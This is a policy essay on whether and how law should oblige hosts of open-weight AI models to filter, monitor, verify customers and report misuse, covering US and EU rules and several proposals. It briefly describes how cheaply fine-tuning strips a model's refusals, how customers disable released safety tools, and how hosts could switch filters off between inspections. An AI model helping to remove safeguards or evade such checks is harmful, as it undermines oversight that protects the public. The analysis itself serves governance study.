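US hosts must report child abuse material they find, but otherwise they largely decide for themselves how closely to police open-weight models. A host can leave filters off, store no text and sell to anyone with a payment card. Several researchers and politicians want the law to remove some of these choices, but they disagree about which ones and whether the host is the right company to hold responsible.

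### From training runs to prompts

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that companies renting out computing power should help governments supervise AI, much as banks help them fight money laundering. Banks must keep records, verify customers' identities and stop illicit payments. The proposal gives these companies four comparable roles. They designed it for frontier AI developers, but noted that the same roles could help regulate services that sell ready-made models.

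| Role | Example from the proposal | What carries over to hosted open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Keep thieves away from model weights | Little, since anyone can download the weights, but customers' prompts still need protection |
| Record keeper | Log how much computing power each customer uses | Nearly everything, since hosts already count tokens for billing |
| Verifier | Check who a customer is and whether its system has the licence it needs | Identity checks, though often of an app maker or router and not of the person typing |
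| Enforcer | Deny computing power to customers who break the rules | Everything, and a managed API can also block a single answer |

Verification is much harder for inference because there is far more activity to check. The proposal concentrates on a few customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Fireworks alone serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which would be more than ten billion requests if the average request used 4,000 tokens. A government office could examine every frontier training run in the country, but it could not examine that many prompts, so software would have to carry out most of any legal duty on inference, with people looking only at the accounts it flags.

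Enforcement can be less disruptive for inference than for training, because the host of a managed API can block one answer in a customer's homework app and leave the app running. A law could therefore require hosts to block answers on weaker evidence than would justify closing an account.

### What US law requires

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would put parts of this scheme into law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said that US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers would have to run Customer Identification Programs, a form of know-your-customer check. According to the National Law Review, providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict access for certain foreign persons or countries.

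The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's tracker entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed it as proposed in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces it to two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could probably still adopt them.

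Even if it did, the rule would miss most hosted use of open-weight models. The 2021 order covers services on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes rented compute but not managed APIs, where the host has already chosen the model. The reporting duty covers training, so it wouldn't apply to someone who only uses Llama to write phishing emails. The rule would be more useful on rented compute, where a provider can't see prompts and a customer's identity is one of the few things it can check.

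Two recent bills have other aims. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, the House Select Committee on China urges Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict cloud access in the same way as exports. The act could keep foreign customers from using American processors, but it wouldn't govern what American customers do with hosted models. The other bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither description mentions a duty for hosts to filter or monitor.

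The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives Airbnb as an example of a company the plan would cover. Officials hoped to discourage use of these models through disclosure rather than a new restriction. Such a rule might have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, but it would place the duty on the app maker and would not address misuse.

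### Where a host fits in EU law

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", defined as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Alibaba is the provider of Qwen. Together AI serves Qwen under Alibaba's name, so it probably isn't a provider. The Act also covers distributors, but defines them as companies that make AI systems available, and it treats a model as one component of a system. A host that sells plain access to another company's weights therefore seems to fit neither category.

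A host or customer who changes a model could become a provider, but European Commission guidelines from 2025 limit this to significant modifications, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model. A customer who did the same to Llama and uploaded the result to a host would probably take on none of a provider's duties.

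The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared this threshold with the one in the revoked US order and with the UK's voluntary approach. All three depend on the computing power used in training, and none creates a duty for inference.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for illegal information that customers supply and ask them to store, provided the services don't know about it or remove it promptly once they do. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on these services. Hugging Face's library fits the Act's description of hosting because users upload the models, and rented compute fits it too.

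A managed API fits the Act's protection for hosts poorly, because the host chooses the weights and its machines generate the answer, while the customer supplies only the prompt. The host may therefore lack that protection for harmful answers. It may also be easier to regulate, because the bar on general monitoring duties might not apply to it. The same Qwen weights could come under different rules depending on whether the customer or the host uploads them. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious European host has some reason to filter and as much reason not to keep records of what its customers do.

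Gomes adds that companies deploying modified models can face claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive compensates people harmed by defective products, so it would suit a faulty medical app better than a model that writes a fraudster's emails as instructed.

### Can hosts do what a law might ask?

Ansari's review, published in September 2026, covers twenty measures that could apply when a model is running. Six monitor use, seven verify that reports about use are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale:

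1. Deployable now: a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use.
2. Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration.
3. Requires research: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: it exists only as an idea.

Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty measures as deployable now, including token counts, account identification, output filters, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the measures, agreeing exactly on five and being one point more cautious on the other two. The agreement score is 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A stricter version, which gives no credit for near misses, is 0.53. Because the second person checked only seven measures,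 the count of fifteen is best treated as approximate.

Ansari's evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter look at Amazon. Ansari examined no specialist host, so the review shows that a law could require a lot of the largest companies without waiting for new technology, but not that Groq or a ten-person start-up is ready to comply. The sample also understates what some hosts already offer. Ansari rates confidential inference as near-term because none of the four companies sells it through its model API, although Phala and NEAR AI already do.

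Ansari then judged 13 of the 20 measures adequate against an unskilled user, but only six against a moderately capable one and three against a state or a sophisticated criminal network. Existing controls are therefore aimed at roughly the people whom inconvenience deters anyway.

A customer who fine-tunes away an open-weight model's refusals removes only the protection that training put into the weights. Separate filters, rate limits and the host's power to suspend the account are outside the weights and can keep working. Ansari still rates output filtering as inadequate against moderately capable fine-tuners, because the rating also covers any filtering built into the model. A host that runs a separate guard model should do better than that rating.

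*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone who has a model can easily disable safety tools released with it. This is one reason to regulate hosts as well as developers. A law that made Alibaba publish a filter with Qwen would do little to restrain a customer who downloads both. On a managed API, the host runs the model, so the customer can't remove the filter unless the host allows it.

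But these controls work only if the host cooperates. Ansari rated each measure against the company that runs the model, once for each of three levels of company capability, giving sixty ratings in all. Only eleven were adequate, and nine of those were for the least capable companies. No measure was adequate against a state that runs its own machines. A private host can evade a filtering rule with far fewer resources than a state has, because it can switch the filter off between inspections. A regulator would need its own evidence, perhaps from unannounced test accounts.

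The wording of a rule would matter too. Amazon's filter is a paid product that customers configure, OpenAI's is a free service that customers have to call separately, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for each category. All of these would probably satisfy a law that required hosts only to "provide" an output filter, even if no customer used them.

### The case for legal duties

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an August article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) proposes including open-weight models in mandatory safety reviews and banning dangerous models that fail. The administration's reviews are voluntary and apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that a ban would be useful, despite the usual objection that people can copy published weights around the world within minutes, because people still need somewhere to get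 the weights and somewhere to run them, and US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would evade a ban, as they evade laws on guns and child abuse images, but MacCarthy argues that it would make the model unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

This would be a light duty for the host of a managed API, which already knows which models it serves and could remove one for every customer without reading any prompts. The duty would be much harder to enforce on rented compute, where the provider normally can't tell which model is running.

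MacCarthy underestimates how easily people can run models without hosts. Kimi K3 fits on one server, and many smaller models run on computers people already own. MacCarthy cites a Chinese model that, with its safeguards removed, answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. A ban would be less effective against someone with that aim than against careless and casual users. MacCarthy concedes that a ban would not cover companies outside US jurisdiction, and looks to cooperation with China to close that gap.

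In a November report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, just as rural phone carriers had come to depend on Huawei equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these models could take six months, though it could stop most of its other uses of them almost immediately.

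The chairmen's strongest evidence about misuse is about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits without help, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen say a few thousand dollars of computing power is enough to remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

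The twelve recommendations are mostly for buyers and the government. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Hosts would be a natural source for this list because they know which weights they serve, but the list wouldn't stop a customer from misusing those models.

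The chairmen's data concerns also give them a reason to favour American hosts. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. If strict legal duties made American hosts expensive, some customers might turn to the developers' own services in China, which is the outcome the chairmen most want to avoid.

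A commentary in War on the Rocks goes further than the chairmen by urging Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models. It leaves open whether platforms such as Hugging Face should have to check the integrity of the models they offer, and how platforms and developers should share liability. It compares the task to the long dispute over Section 230, the US law that shields internet platforms from most claims over what their users post. Section 230 raises much the same difficulty as the Digital Services Act, because a hosted model's answer isn't something a user posted.

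### Would duties push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can make them harder to supervise without making them much safer. People who lose an approved route may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or their own machines. Gomes compares three policies. The first restricts access without offering a good alternative, and use moves to places with little oversight. In the second, the government also offers an alternative, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, so more use stays where auditors can see it. The third, which Gomes prefers, leaves the weights open and builds checks into the hardware that runs them.

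The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors around US export controls. This shows that buyers will evade a ban on something scarce and valuable, but they might not go to the same trouble to avoid a content filter. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Many of those employees were presumably moving towards hosted services rather than away from them, so the survey is at least as consistent with people seeking convenience as with people avoiding supervision.

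Gomes's argument is therefore stronger against a ban than against moderate duties on hosts. A host that filters for malware still gives people access to the model, so a cheap hosted service with reasonable checks resembles Gomes's monitored alternative. But overly strict checks could drive lawful customers away, as happened with Hugging Face's security team when commercial models refused to analyse an attack. An approval process open to small organisations would reduce this risk.

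Gomes also raises a problem of fairness to countries that depend on foreign hosts. According to a study Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer graphics processors. Elsewhere, a company that can't run a large model itself has to send its data to a foreign host. If Congress required American hosts to keep prompts, a clinic in a country without such data centres would have to accept US monitoring of its patients' data or use a weaker model. Congress could require filters and ban long-term storage of foreign customers' text, though those customers would still have to trust hosts to comply.

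### Privacy and small hosts

Ansari sees a rule on monitoring individual prompts as closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. A person may tell a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage, whereas a training run usually reveals little about anyone's private life. Ansari also considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need.

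Requiring hosts to keep prompts would also create new collections of data that thieves could steal, like the one that leaked from Together AI. If hosts kept only a classifier's scores, they would struggle to distinguish someone planning a crime from a novelist writing about one. Lawmakers would have to decide whether hosts may briefly store flagged text, as Amazon does for OpenAI's closed models.

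A law could also accidentally ban confidential inference, in which hosts promise that they can't read prompts, by requiring hosts to be able to read suspicious ones. If the law instead required a working filter, without specifying where it runs, hosts could run the filter inside the protected machine.

A separate objection is that compliance costs would weigh most on small hosts. Suppose compliance takes five employees at $150,000 a year each, or $750,000 in total. That is less than 0.1% of Fireworks' annual revenue of about $1 billion, but 15% for a host with revenue of $5 million. High fixed costs would favour Amazon and Microsoft over the smaller companies that now compete with them on price.

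Exempting small hosts would solve that problem, but people with bad intentions would look for the exempt hosts. Routers that retry failed requests on other hosts could also send their requests to those hosts by accident. It would be better to scale expensive duties, such as human review, with a host's size and apply the cheap ones to everyone. A small host can run a free guard model, and a router could run one filter for all the hosts it uses.

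### What five rules would change

The table compares five possible rules by their effect on the services described earlier.

| Rule | What would change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on by default | Fireworks, Together AI and Google's Llama 4 service would have to add one | Well-disguised requests |
| Identity checks for high volumes | Hosts would have to verify large customers before serving them | Dangerous requests in small numbers, and stolen accounts |
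| Equal monitoring of open and closed models of like capability | Amazon and Google would have to watch the strongest open-weight models more closely | Misuse of weaker models |
| Incident reporting | Regulators would learn how often hosts find serious misuse | Anything a host doesn't look for |
| Safe harbour for hosts that comply | Hosts would gain legal protection by meeting a standard | Hosts that see little risk of a lawsuit |

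A default-filter rule would need a performance standard as well as a list of harms. Otherwise Microsoft's existing default filter, which missed nearly all the hacking content in the test by Kang and colleagues, could comply unchanged. A regulator could set minimum scores on a private set of test prompts about hacking, fraud and weapons, with a limit on false alarms. Hosts could let approved customers turn the filter off. Of the five rules, this one would probably reduce casual misuse the most, because the filter would act before any harm occurs and cover people who never see a settings page.

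Volume is a poor test for dangerous use of a managed API. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a million phishing emails of 500 tokens each would cost $500, while twenty questions about a nerve agent, at 2,000 tokens each including the answers, would cost four cents. A threshold low enough to catch the phisher would also cover many small businesses, and no practical threshold would catch the person asking about nerve agents. Identity checks triggered by spending would work better on rented compute. Renting a server for Kimi K3 at $42 an hour costs $1,000 in about a day, so a check at $1,000 would cover nearly anyone who made serious use of the model on a rented server.

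Zhipu's model is a plausible first case for monitoring open-weight models as closely as equally capable closed ones. Google's strictest logging rules cover Claude Mythos but no open-weight model. If Zhipu's model really matches Mythos Preview at hacking, it is hard to justify monitoring only Mythos on the basis of capability. Someone would have to test each important release, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done with Zhipu's model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach to releasing weights, with open release where it is safe and delay where it isn't, and the same tests could inform those decisions too.

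However, monitoring open-weight and closed models equally would drive away more users of open-weight models, both lawful users and offenders, because they can download the model and run it elsewhere. A customer who dislikes Google's logging of Claude Mythos can't run that model anywhere else. Lawmakers could reduce the loss of users by asking hosts of open-weight models to store scores instead of text, even where a closed model's developer insists on text.

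Incident reporting would be the least burdensome rule to start with. The jump in trafficking reports after the REPORT Act suggests that a reporting duty can get companies to disclose information they already hold. But a host that never checks for misuse would have nothing to report, and others might send reports as useless to investigators as Amazon's on its training data. Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring annual figures for each model as well as reports of serious cases. The figures would include accounts reviewed, accounts closed and successful appeals, so a host that had reviewed no accounts would have to report that.

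A safe harbour would protect hosts from claims over a customer's misuse if they met set standards, such as having a tested filter and acting promptly on complaints. It would also weaken hosts' incentive not to look for abuse, since what they find may make them liable for failing to act when they could otherwise have pleaded ignorance. The Digital Services Act deals with this by letting hosting services search voluntarily for illegal material without losing their protection for that reason alone. In the United States, a safe harbour would be worth little to a host that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit, so Congress would probably have to settle when hosts are liable before it could offer them much protection.
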